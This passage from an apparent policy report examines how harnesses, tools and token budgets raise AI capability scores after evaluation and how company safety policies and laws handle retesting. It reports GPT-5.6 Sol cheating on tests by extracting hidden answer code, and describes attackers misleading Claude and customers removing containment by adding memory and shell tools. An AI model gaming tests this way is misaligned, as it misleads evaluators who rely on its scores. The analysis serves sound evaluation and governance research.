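|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 2 h 42 min |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both of these changes | About 5 h 15 min |
| Codex in place of METR's harness | Less than 1 h |

The tasks for the Codex run weren't exactly the same, but the gap is large enough to matter. If METR had tested only with OpenAI's own harness, it would have started its forecast from less than half the horizon it found.

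A better harness could also use up the margin. It would have to lengthen the horizon more than sevenfold, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours. AISI found a sevenfold increase in its cyber tests just from raising the token budget. METR had already allowed 32 million tokens and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so it had probably captured most of the improvement from a larger budget. But a smaller harness improvement would be enough if the models improved too. If new models reached the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes, a harness that lengthened their horizon by half would take them to 20 hours.

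METR had some protection against this because OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation methods or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. But METR didn't verify this statement, which covers only what OpenAI knew at the time. The assessment also left out misuse, where an outsider's harness matters most.

### When the measurement gives three answers

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in ReAct. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's usual method counts cheating attempts as failures and gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270.

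The usual method put Sol at 11.3 hours, still below the 20-hour worst case that METR had projected for April, two months earlier. Both of the other methods put it far above 20 hours. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR had also changed its set of tasks since the forecast, so this comparison is only a loose check on it.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it made no new six-month projection. It concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That judgement is reasonable, but a numerical margin is of little use when the starting score could be either 11 or 270 hours.

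An evaluator who allows for measurement error in the margin can make the margin smaller, without accepting more risk, by writing more long tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the best estimate with the old set to 2.3 times with the new one.

Models have been improving faster than evaluators can write such tasks. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not establish an upper bound on its abilities. In its November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and a single task, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In the same month,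 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Judgements can differ even when reviewers have much better access. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

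### How AISI looks for the best score

An evaluator who searches well for a good harness can leave a smaller margin for later improvement. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the institute's checklist for making this search more consistent. Researchers first establish a baseline score, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They then look for crude failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly and work through the prompting methods that might help. They report both successful and failed ideas, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

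AISI also uses these experiments to represent different attackers. One may know a lot about computer networks but little about AI. Another may be able to build an elaborate harness but not judge whether its answers are good. A third may have more money for computation. An evaluator could report a separate best score and margin for each attacker. AISI adds that a model's score under heavy elicitation today may indicate what future models will do with less help, though it calls this an area of ongoing interest and reports no test of the idea.

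The page mentions research showing that elicitation can be worth "between five and twenty times" more training compute. This range seems to come from Davidson and colleagues, but they gave 5 and 20 as lower bounds on gains, so an evaluator who read 20 as the maximum would set the margin too low. Many of their cases also involved fine-tuning.

A good search can also produce too high an estimate by fitting the harness to the test tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups and refers to AISI's protocol for the details. Testers explore freely with two to five tasks, improve the prompts and settings on another 70% to 80%, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. They shouldn't look at the final group until they have finished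 tuning. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents but says many of its practices apply to them.

This division is a sensible defence against overfitting, but it leaves few tasks for the final score, which matters most. With 200 tasks in total, that score might depend on 50, and chance alone could move it by more than 10 points in either direction. The network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks in each group matters more.

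### A worked release decision

Suppose a company has 200 private cyberattack tasks, and its policy requires extra safeguards for any model that might be able to solve at least 50% of them. The new model solves 28% in the company's ordinary harness. The testers explore with 4 tasks, tune the harness on 146 and hold out 50 for the final test. With their best harness, the model solves 42% of the tuning tasks and 18 of the 50 held-out tasks (36%).

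They take 36% as the best-elicited score, because part of the 42% probably comes from fitting the harness to the tuning tasks. They add a margin of 10 points for later improvement and get 46%. The company releases the model without the extra safeguards.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Score | Margin in points | Total | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
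| None | 36% | 10 | 46% | No |
| Use the ordinary harness | 28% | 10 | 38% | No |
| Use the tuning tasks | 42% | 10 | 52% | Yes |
| Take the top of METR's range for harness gains | 36% | 16 | 52% | Yes |
| Take the top of the 95% interval for 18 out of 50 | 50% | 10 | 60% | Yes |
| Allow three attempts, which solve 45% | 45% | 10 | 55% | Yes |

Four of the five changes reverse the decision. One of these, using the tuning tasks, is a mistake, but the other three are defensible. Allowing several attempts is clearly right if the attacker can check the result and start over. Using the top of the interval makes sense if missing a dangerous model would be much worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one.

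Measuring the margin from the ordinary harness's score doesn't change the decision, but it makes the decision look much safer than it is. The 10-point margin then has to cover the 8 points that the testers would have found themselves, leaving only 2 for anyone else's improvements. Readers can learn little from a margin unless the evaluator also reports how hard the testers tried to find improvements.

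The company might prefer to take its margin from the Princeton study, but there are several ways to apply that result to a model that starts at 36%. A relative gain of 40% gives 50%, and adding 23 percentage points gives 59%. The evaluator could also compare odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The attacker raised the odds from 58:42 to 81:19, a factor of about 3.1, and the same increase here gives 64%. With the threshold at 50%, safeguards are required under all three methods, though the first result is barely high enough. If the threshold were 55%, safeguards would be required under the second and third methods but not the first, and the study gives no reason to prefer one method over another.

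All three also involve some double counting, because the Princeton baseline was a single attempt in an existing harness, while the 36% already includes the company's own improvements. The fairest fix would be to give a team the attacker's budget, let it start from the company's best harness and measure how much further it gets. This costs more than taking a number from a paper, but computation would be only $36 per attacker, so staff time would probably be the main expense.

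A very large margin would avoid most of these arguments. With a margin of 40 points, any model that scored 10% or more would need the extra safeguards. The test would then hardly distinguish between models, and the company might as well apply the safeguards to all of them, whatever their scores. That could be the right policy if the ability is dangerous enough.

### Why an average can't bound a rare large gain

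All these margins assume that past gains are a guide to future ones. Evaluators can test this assumption in the experiments with several models by trying to predict one model's result from the others. In Amazon's test of new editing tools, five of the six models gained at most 5.0 points, while the sixth, GPT-5-nano, gained 20.8. An evaluator who had seen only the other five results might have doubled the largest gain to be safe and chosen a margin of 10 points, less than half of GPT-5-nano's gain.

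Harness-Bench gives a similar result. For nine of its ten models, the best and worst harnesses were at most 9.5 points apart, but for the tenth they were 39.2 points apart. Even with that model included, the average gap can't be more than 12.5 points, less than a third of the largest gap.

Both exceptions were small models, and companies worry most about releasing large ones. But strong models can also make large gains. Better memory settings raised the ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by at least 25 points each.

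The same method can also have very different effects on different tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's training of InstructGPT to follow instructions improved instruction-following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would have. On some other language tests, the gain was equivalent to a more than 130-fold increase, and on many there was no gain. This training changed the model's weights, so the size of the gains is little guide to the effect of changing a harness. But the variation shows that an average over tests can badly misrepresent the effect on the test that matters.

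Collecting more cases reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If the next case comes from the same distribution as nine earlier ones, its gain has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest yet. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cases exceed a given margin, an evaluator would need about 300 independent cases, none of which exceeded it. No experiment described so far has nearly that many, and results from last year's models may not apply to this year's.

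A release also gives many people a chance to find an improvement. Suppose 50 teams each try to build a better harness, and each has an independent 1% chance of a gain larger than the margin. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%. With 200 teams, it is 87%. If the successful team publishes its code, everyone else can use it, so the risk depends on the best harness anyone builds and hardly at all on the average team's gain.

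Evaluators can do better by looking for the causes of large gains. Grok Code Fast 1 had been failing to write valid patches, and the official ARC-AGI-3 harness had been discarding Sol's reasoning. Someone who read the logs could have found and fixed either problem before the final test, and the measured score would then have included the gain. A smaller margin for later improvement is easier to defend after a thorough search for such problems.

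Evaluators will still miss some causes of later improvement. For example, they couldn't tell from Qwen3-8B's score of zero on one HotpotQA question that a different search query would let it answer. A margin of 10 points might cover the next improvement or fall 30 points short, so evaluators also need a way to find out after release that improvements have exceeded the margin. METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an end date. A company that gives a margin without an end date is implicitly promising that nobody will ever find a better harness than the margin allows for.

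## Which runtime changes call for a new evaluation under company policies and laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy on when to retest a released model, and the European Union and California have relevant laws. Most of these rules concern new or retrained models. A customer who changes only the harness rarely triggers a new test, though the developer may have to take the change into account later.

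### Anthropic's reports every three to six months

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The company's policy page, updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), still lists it as the newest version. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date, with evidence of their capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must therefore reassess a released model even if nobody has retrained it.

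Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also does so within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic does not mention prompts, tools, memory settings or token budgets in either trigger. A new harness could double a smaller Anthropic model's score and still leave it below the company's best model, so the first trigger might not apply even if it were read to include harness changes.

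Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had more mechanical triggers for a new evaluation. From October 2024, Anthropic had to run a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a phrase broad enough to include better harnesses. Effective compute combines training computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The six-month interval had originally been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

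In its review of its first year, on an earlier copy of the policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. It also admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" the policy then required, because its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence.

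In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and a rule that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. Testers then had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further research would change the results. Version 3.4 of the policy has no numerical margin and no detailed standard for elicitation. It recommends that developers of models with dangerous chemical or biological abilities make a strong argument that using the product or stealing the weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument has to cover the harnesses those people could build, although the policy doesn't mention harnesses.

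### OpenAI's test for significant new features

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still applying it to Astra on 1 September 2026, while rewriting it. Of the three company policies, it has the broadest triggers. OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. The examples include:

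- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- agents that substantially advance what AI can do, including important ones used only inside the company
- small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains
- major changes in how an existing model is available, such as "significant new features"

A memory feature or tool that OpenAI adds to its products could therefore call for new tests even if the weights stay the same. That depends on whether the change counts as "significant", and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. This is hard to judge in advance. The two memory settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 might not have looked significant before anyone ran the games.

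OpenAI's rule that testers use the best available harness can't cover a harness invented after the test. OpenAI monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests "as needed", with no deadline. It takes this uncertainty into account in its assessments but sets no numerical margin for it.

Some of the thresholds already describe agents. One of the two definitions of the Critical level in cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a test without tools couldn't rule that level out.

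A harness change can also weaken a safeguard without changing any capability score. OpenAI lists several ways a company could argue that a model that might cause harm by itself is safe, one of which is that the system around the model prevents it from acting on the outside world or from persisting long enough to do damage. A customer may remove both restrictions by adding lasting memory and a shell tool, which lets the model run commands on a computer. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, and a case like this could qualify.

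### Google DeepMind's check for material gains

Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, includes an assessment under the framework.

Google DeepMind does a full assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it looks for new abilities or material gains after each round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. It repeats the full assessment if it finds either and believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. It compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment. Comparing only with the previous version could miss a large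 cumulative gain, such as 30 points from ten updates that each add 3.

Versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A customer's harness is neither a new version nor a round of post-training, so it doesn't start this process. Google DeepMind also monitors its models after release and may update its risk assessments as a result, but it doesn't specify how large a capability gain would require an update.

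Google DeepMind's standard for the tests themselves is more forward-looking. It seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it can assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. It recognises that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and says the tests should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than Google. That expectation seems reasonable for building models, but less so for building harnesses, since the Schema and Strands teams outscored the official ARC-AGI-3 harness by a wide margin without the resources of a large AI company.

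As a safety margin, the framework sets an alert threshold slightly below each danger threshold. The alert threshold is meant to warn Google DeepMind that a model might cross the danger threshold before the next assessment. The company can move the alert threshold or test more often if progress speeds up, but the framework doesn't specify how large the gap between the two thresholds should be.

In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The current version has no such intervals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This criticism applies to all three companies here, because each decides for itself whether a gain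 is "material" or "significant".

### What the laws add

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that policies like these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), it requires certain developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents.

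The duty to post a report also applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model. The Act leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. It also requires them to follow their published frameworks, so a large developer that promised in its framework to retest a model after adding a tool would be legally required to do so.

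Companies can limit this effect by keeping their legal commitments in a separate document. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of its *Preparedness Framework* to the Californian and European requirements. The *Preparedness Framework* also includes practices that go beyond the law.

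New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It will probably leave open a similar question about which modifications are substantial.

Under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce any serious risks to the public. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a customer who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. A new prompt, tool, memory setting or token budget uses no training compute, so responsibility for the model stays with its original developer.

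The EU's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It comes closer than the other texts to naming harness changes. Companies that sign it agree to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities through additional tools or more computation at runtime, and a material change in how other systems use the model.

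The Code also has the strictest requirements for the tests themselves. Signatories must elicit the model's capabilities as well as realistic attackers could, using a harness like the ones they expect in practice. They must leave a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that underestimated the model, but the Code doesn't set a size for it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main triggers | Does a harness change count? | Safety margin |
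|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | In effect, voluntary | Three to six months; a significantly more capable model | Not by itself | No number |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Voluntary; still in use in September, with a rewrite under way | A new or significantly changed deployment | It can, if OpenAI makes the change | No number |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | In effect, voluntary | A new model; a material gain in a later version | Not by itself | Alert thresholds, no fixed size |
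| EU Act and Code | Act in force, Code voluntary | A change that undermines the case for accepting the risks | Yes, if material | Required by the Code, no number |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A new or substantially modified model | Depends on the developer's framework | None set by the Act |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Probably similar to California's | Probably similar to California's | Probably similar to California's |

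### A customer adds memory and a shell

Suppose a security company uses a released model hosted on the developer's servers. Its agent can read code but can't run it, and the harness discards the model's reasoning after every step. The agent solves 20% of a private set of tasks that involve breaking into a test network. After the company sets the harness to retain the reasoning and adds a shell tool, the agent solves 40%.

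The developer's obligations depend more on what its testers found before release than on this doubling. If they tested with a shell and retained reasoning and measured 45%, the developer has already accounted for this level of performance. If their best score on comparable tasks was 25%, the customer's result shows that they underestimated the agent by at least 15 points, and a 10-point safety margin would have been too small. The following table assumes the second case.

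| Rule | Who has to act? | What the text leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nobody immediately. Anthropic must cover the model in its next Risk Report if it is still available. | Whether the new tests must use a harness as good as the customer's |
| OpenAI | Nobody automatically. OpenAI reassesses its tests "as needed". | Whether one customer's result creates that need, and how soon OpenAI must respond |
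| Google DeepMind | Nobody automatically. Monitoring after release may lead to a new assessment. | How large a gain in a customer's harness would have to be |
| EU Code | Probably the developer, if it has signed the Code and knows about the result. | Whether one customer's tool changes the model's capabilities or only reveals them |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, unless the developer's framework treats this as a substantial modification or otherwise requires a test. | Whether a model can be "modified" if its weights are the same |
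| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody yet. | Probably the same point as in California |

OpenAI's policy applies differently to the two parts of the change. OpenAI supplies retained reasoning, so it should have considered whether the feature was a significant change before offering it. A customer who turns it on months later isn't changing OpenAI's deployment. The shell tool belongs to the customer, and OpenAI may never have tested that combination. If OpenAI built both features into a product for everyone, the case for a new evaluation would be much stronger, because OpenAI would be making a significant change. But new capability tests might still be unnecessary if OpenAI had already placed the model at the highest threshold and had safeguards for that level.

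None of these provisions requires the customer to test the agent for dangerous abilities or report the results. Customers do have to follow the developer's terms. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), for example, describes rules that took effect on 12 November, including new controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. Such rules restrict what customers may do with an agent, but a customer can obey all of them and still build an agent more capable than any the developer tested.

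The developer may also not know that anything has changed. Its servers receive the list of tools with each request, so it could notice the new shell, but it wouldn't see the success rate. The customer knows that rate only because it ran a test, and most customers would have no reason to measure how well their agent breaks into networks. If someone runs a stolen copy of the model on their own computers, the developer can't see the list of tools either.

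### How broad should the triggers be?

A duty to retest after every harness change would be unworkable. A developer with 10,000 business customers, each changing its harness once a month, would face 120,000 changes a year. At about $5,000 for a 100-task test like AISI's, testing them all would cost $600 million a year, not counting any trials by human experts. Most of the changes would be trivial, such as a new greeting or a reworded instruction.

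Noise would also cause false alarms. If reruns varied as much as they did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, an unchanged agent's score on a test of 50 tasks would rise by three tasks (6 points) or more about one time in six. A rule requiring a full evaluation after any 5-point rise would waste a lot of effort on chance results. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month cycle is evidence that frequent testing can make each test worse.

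Narrow triggers are also easier to enforce. A company can easily tell whether it has released a new model or whether six months have passed. It is much harder to predict whether a regulator will call a new tool "material", and a cautious company might delay a useful security fix because it could count as a material change. Customers would also struggle to do the testing themselves, because they don't have the private test sets, and giving thousands of companies detailed tests of bioweapons knowledge would be risky.

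The argument for broad triggers is that narrow ones would miss large gains. A trigger based on training compute would have missed both Sol's 25-point gain from memory settings and the sevenfold longer time horizons that AISI estimated for a larger token budget. Scheduled retests would catch such gains eventually, but if better harnesses appear at random times, a developer that retests every six months will find each one about three months late on average. Companies have already accepted part of this argument. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the common commitments, along with timetables for testing that can extend beyond release.

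Broad triggers make most sense for changes that a developer makes for all its customers. There are far fewer of these, each one affects many people, and the developer already has the tests. It could run a short automated test whenever it adds a tool, changes a memory feature or raises a token limit, and run a full evaluation only if the score has risen since the last full evaluation by more than chance would explain. Google DeepMind's check for material gains already works roughly like this for new versions of a model. Extending it to the company's own harnesses would mean running it after product updates as well as after post-training.

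For changes that customers make, retesting the model would be more practical than inspecting each customer. The developer could test its released models at fixed intervals in the best harnesses publicly available at the time, including any that customers have reported. Anthropic could include the results in its three-to-six-month reports. If a new harness raised scores on many tasks at once, the developer could run the next test early. Retesting wouldn't reveal a harness that an attacker keeps private, so the developer would still need a safety margin and safeguards that work without knowing which harness is in use.

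## A proposal to govern capability gains that do not come from the model

Most of these rules make the company that trained the model responsible for testing it. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this approach model-level governance and argue that it becomes less effective as more of an agent's ability comes from what people add after training. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

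Model-level governance assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the data and computation used to train it. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, so regulators have few companies to watch. But someone who improves an agent with a new harness may need very little money and doesn't have to tell the model's developer. Goemans and colleagues want to keep model-level governance but add other kinds.

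### Three kinds of gain

Inference gain comes from using more computation to run a model, for example through a larger token budget or repeated attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, harnesses and teams of agents. For example, Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as systems gain. Such fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so systems gain is broader than runtime modification.

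Asset gain comes from something the developer's testers don't have, such as classified data or special hardware. For example, a government might give an agent its private list of undisclosed software flaws. Nobody has published a measurement of such a gain. Goemans and colleagues cite a case from Davidson's survey in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, but the survey drew on published research, so it is only indirect evidence about secret data.

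The paper describes three ways in which model-level governance can deteriorate. In elicitation failure, developers find it harder to discover what others will be able to do with their models. In mitigation failure, they find it harder to contain the dangerous abilities they do discover. The third is a rise in overhang cost, the expected harm from missing an ability, which can happen even if the tests stay equally good. For example, testers might always miss one dangerous ability in twenty, but a missed ability that once threatened a small company might now threaten a national network. The paper concentrates on elicitation failure.

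### Testing for a particular attacker

Goemans and colleagues suggest replacing the question "what is the model capable of" with what an actor with given resources could get from it in a given time. If s(M, H) is again the score of model M in harness H, the old question asks for the highest score over every possible harness, which nobody can search. The new one asks for

max s(M, H), for H in 𝓗(r, t)

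where 𝓗(r, t) is the set of harnesses that someone with resources r could build or obtain in time t. Testers can explore this smaller set by giving a team the same money and time.

The $36 experiment by Wei and colleagues is close to such a test. It used 8 GPU-hours, equivalent to one hour on eight GPUs. They report that OpenAI gave o3 12 attempts at each security task and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts, but that neither company let the agent revise its prompt or its way of working between attempts. An attacker with a small budget could let the agent revise both.

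The set 𝓗(r, t) also grows as people publish better harnesses, even if the attacker's resources stay the same. A finding about "an attacker with $36" will therefore become outdated, so it needs a date.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that testers describe the attacker in writing before they start, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. The description covers the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without it, two teams could both test for "a novice" while one allows the novice a day and the other a year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company policy that already ties elicitation effort to the attacker's resources, but criticises it for not specifying those resources.

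This kind of test could catch gains from larger token budgets, ordinary tools and well-known harnesses. It would miss gains that depend on an idea the test team didn't think of, or on more resources than the team had. Missing a gain is most serious for an open-weight model because, as Zhang points out, the developer can't withdraw the weights or monitor their use after people have downloaded them.

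### Sharing, monitoring and forecasting

Developers could also share elicitation work with each other, outside testers and national security authorities. An authority could test a model with its own classified data, which would catch some asset gains. But the result might not apply to a different government's data, and partners can share only the techniques they know.

After release, developers could watch leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media, and retest their models when a new technique appears. They would have found Bölük's edit tool and the Schema harness this way, because the makers of both described them publicly. Developers would have to repeat the test on private tasks, since a high leaderboard score might come from a program like the one that solved ALFWorld without calling the model, rather than from a real gain. They would miss any harness kept private. If a model's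 weights are downloadable, its developer might learn about a public harness but would have no control over copies already in use.

Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for inference gain and hardly workable for asset gain. AISI's token-budget results fit this view, but forecasters would probably still miss the largest systems gains.

### Rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud providers

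Under system governance, a company that builds a product on someone else's model would test the product and add safeguards if it were much more capable than the model alone. Few products would meet this condition, and Goemans and colleagues admit that they are hard to identify. The proposal is also somewhat circular, because someone has to test a product to find out whether it needs testing.

Entity governance covers the whole company, including its safety committees, reporting channels and internal rules. For example, a company could require an extra review whenever it releases a model with longer reasoning or an unusual harness. Agent governance covers what agents may do on their own and how they interact with each other. Its tools include unique identifiers and limits on access.

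| Remedy | Changes it could catch | Changes it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| System governance | A commercial hacking agent that far outperforms its model | A system nobody has recognised as unusually capable |
| Entity governance | A developer's own new memory feature or higher token limit | Changes made by individuals with downloaded weights |
| Agent governance | Agents that delegate work through services that check identifiers | Agents that avoid those services |
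| Cloud governance | A very large token budget on rented computers | Small budgets, and computers the attacker owns |
| Societal resilience | None, but it can limit the harm from any of them | Attacks on targets that lack the defences |

Cloud governance relies on the companies that rent out computers. They could verify who their customers are, scan for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these methods look most promising in combination. Suppose, for example, that 20 of a provider's 100,000 customers are attackers. A scan that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else produces 18 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If the provider flags only customers who also show a spike in computation, as half of attackers and 1% of others do, 9 attackers and about 10 innocent customers remain. This assumes the two signals are independent,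 but legitimate security companies would often set off both, so the real number of false alarms would be higher.

The spike may also be too small to notice. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, 100 attempts at a cyber task cost $1,000, whereas ARC Prize's cheapest run of GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle games cost more than $17,000. Goemans and colleagues are uncertain whether misuse would stand out, and they say privacy law and the cost of monitoring are further obstacles.

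Societal resilience means preparing people and institutions to withstand attacks that get past all other safeguards. The US government's AI Action Plan, for example, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. This could stop someone from obtaining a dangerous sequence, no matter which harness helped design it. Cyberattacks don't go through a comparable supplier that could screen them, so the defence has to be in the target's own systems.

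### Did outsiders surprise the developers?

Goemans and colleagues write that developers can't predict every way people will use their models, and cite three sources. All three show that harnesses matter, but only one has evidence that a developer was surprised.

The first concerns Poetiq, a company that built a harness for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The harness also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, so the gain came from extra computation as well as a better system. Google already knew that extra computation could help and had its own version of the model that used more of it, Gemini 3 Deep Think. On one puzzle, Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96.

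The second, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It doesn't say whether the developers expected this. But in one of its examples, the developer knew a better configuration than many outsiders were using. MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on a test with simulated users through the company's own interface than through the standard one.

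The third source, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes real misuse by a group that the company believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group built an attack system around Claude Code, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its system mostly combined existing security tools. Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would continue to develop, but the speed stood out. This partly supports the claim, though the attackers also misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so the case involves mitigation failure too. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its service and then banned the accounts. It could have done neither if the group had been running downloaded weights.

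A direct test would compare a developer's best score before release with the best score outsiders reached on the same tasks over the following year. The closest published case may be GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Schema than with OpenAI's recommended settings. However, OpenAI wasn't trying to find the model's highest possible score.

### The model as the main constraint

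Goemans and colleagues answer two objections. One is that the model still limits what any harness can achieve, so the model remains the best thing to govern. The ARC-AGI-2 results support this objection fairly well. Poetiq's harness added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 88.1% without a harness, and Imbue's (2026) harness raised that by 7 points. The comparison is rough, since Imbue used public puzzles and ARC Prize verified Poetiq's result on private ones, but the new model seems to have contributed much more than either harness. ARC Prize adds that such harnesses work only if the model already contains knowledge of the subject.

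Goemans and colleagues reply that harnesses and extra computation let more people achieve dangerous results, even if the most advanced results still require the best models. This claim is narrower than the one about where progress comes from, but more relevant to safety. Suppose an attack becomes practical at a score of 50%, the best restricted model scores 70%, and a downloadable model scores 35%. A harness that adds 20 points to the downloadable model leaves the highest score at 70%, but makes the attack practical for anyone who can run the weights.

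Liu cites a test in which a weaker model overtook a stronger one in this way. On SkillsBench, which measures the effect of giving agents files of written instructions and examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.7% with the files, while the larger Opus 4.5 scored 22.0% without them. Files that the models wrote for themselves brought no meaningful benefit, so the gain depended on files written by people who knew how to do the tasks. An attacker without that knowledge would have to find someone else's files.

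The other objection is that the new forms of governance are premature or unworkable. Company rules can become a box-ticking exercise, there are too many products to oversee, and cloud monitoring faces legal and technical barriers. Goemans and colleagues largely accept these points, but reply that waiting until model-level governance has clearly failed would leave nothing ready to replace it. That is a good reason to study the alternatives, as the paper mostly recommends, but not enough to justify adopting any particular one, because the paper doesn't estimate their costs or rank them. Testing against a described attacker and monitoring public harnesses seem the easiest to start with, since developers can do both without a new law or access to anyone's private data.

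### Approving the harness separately

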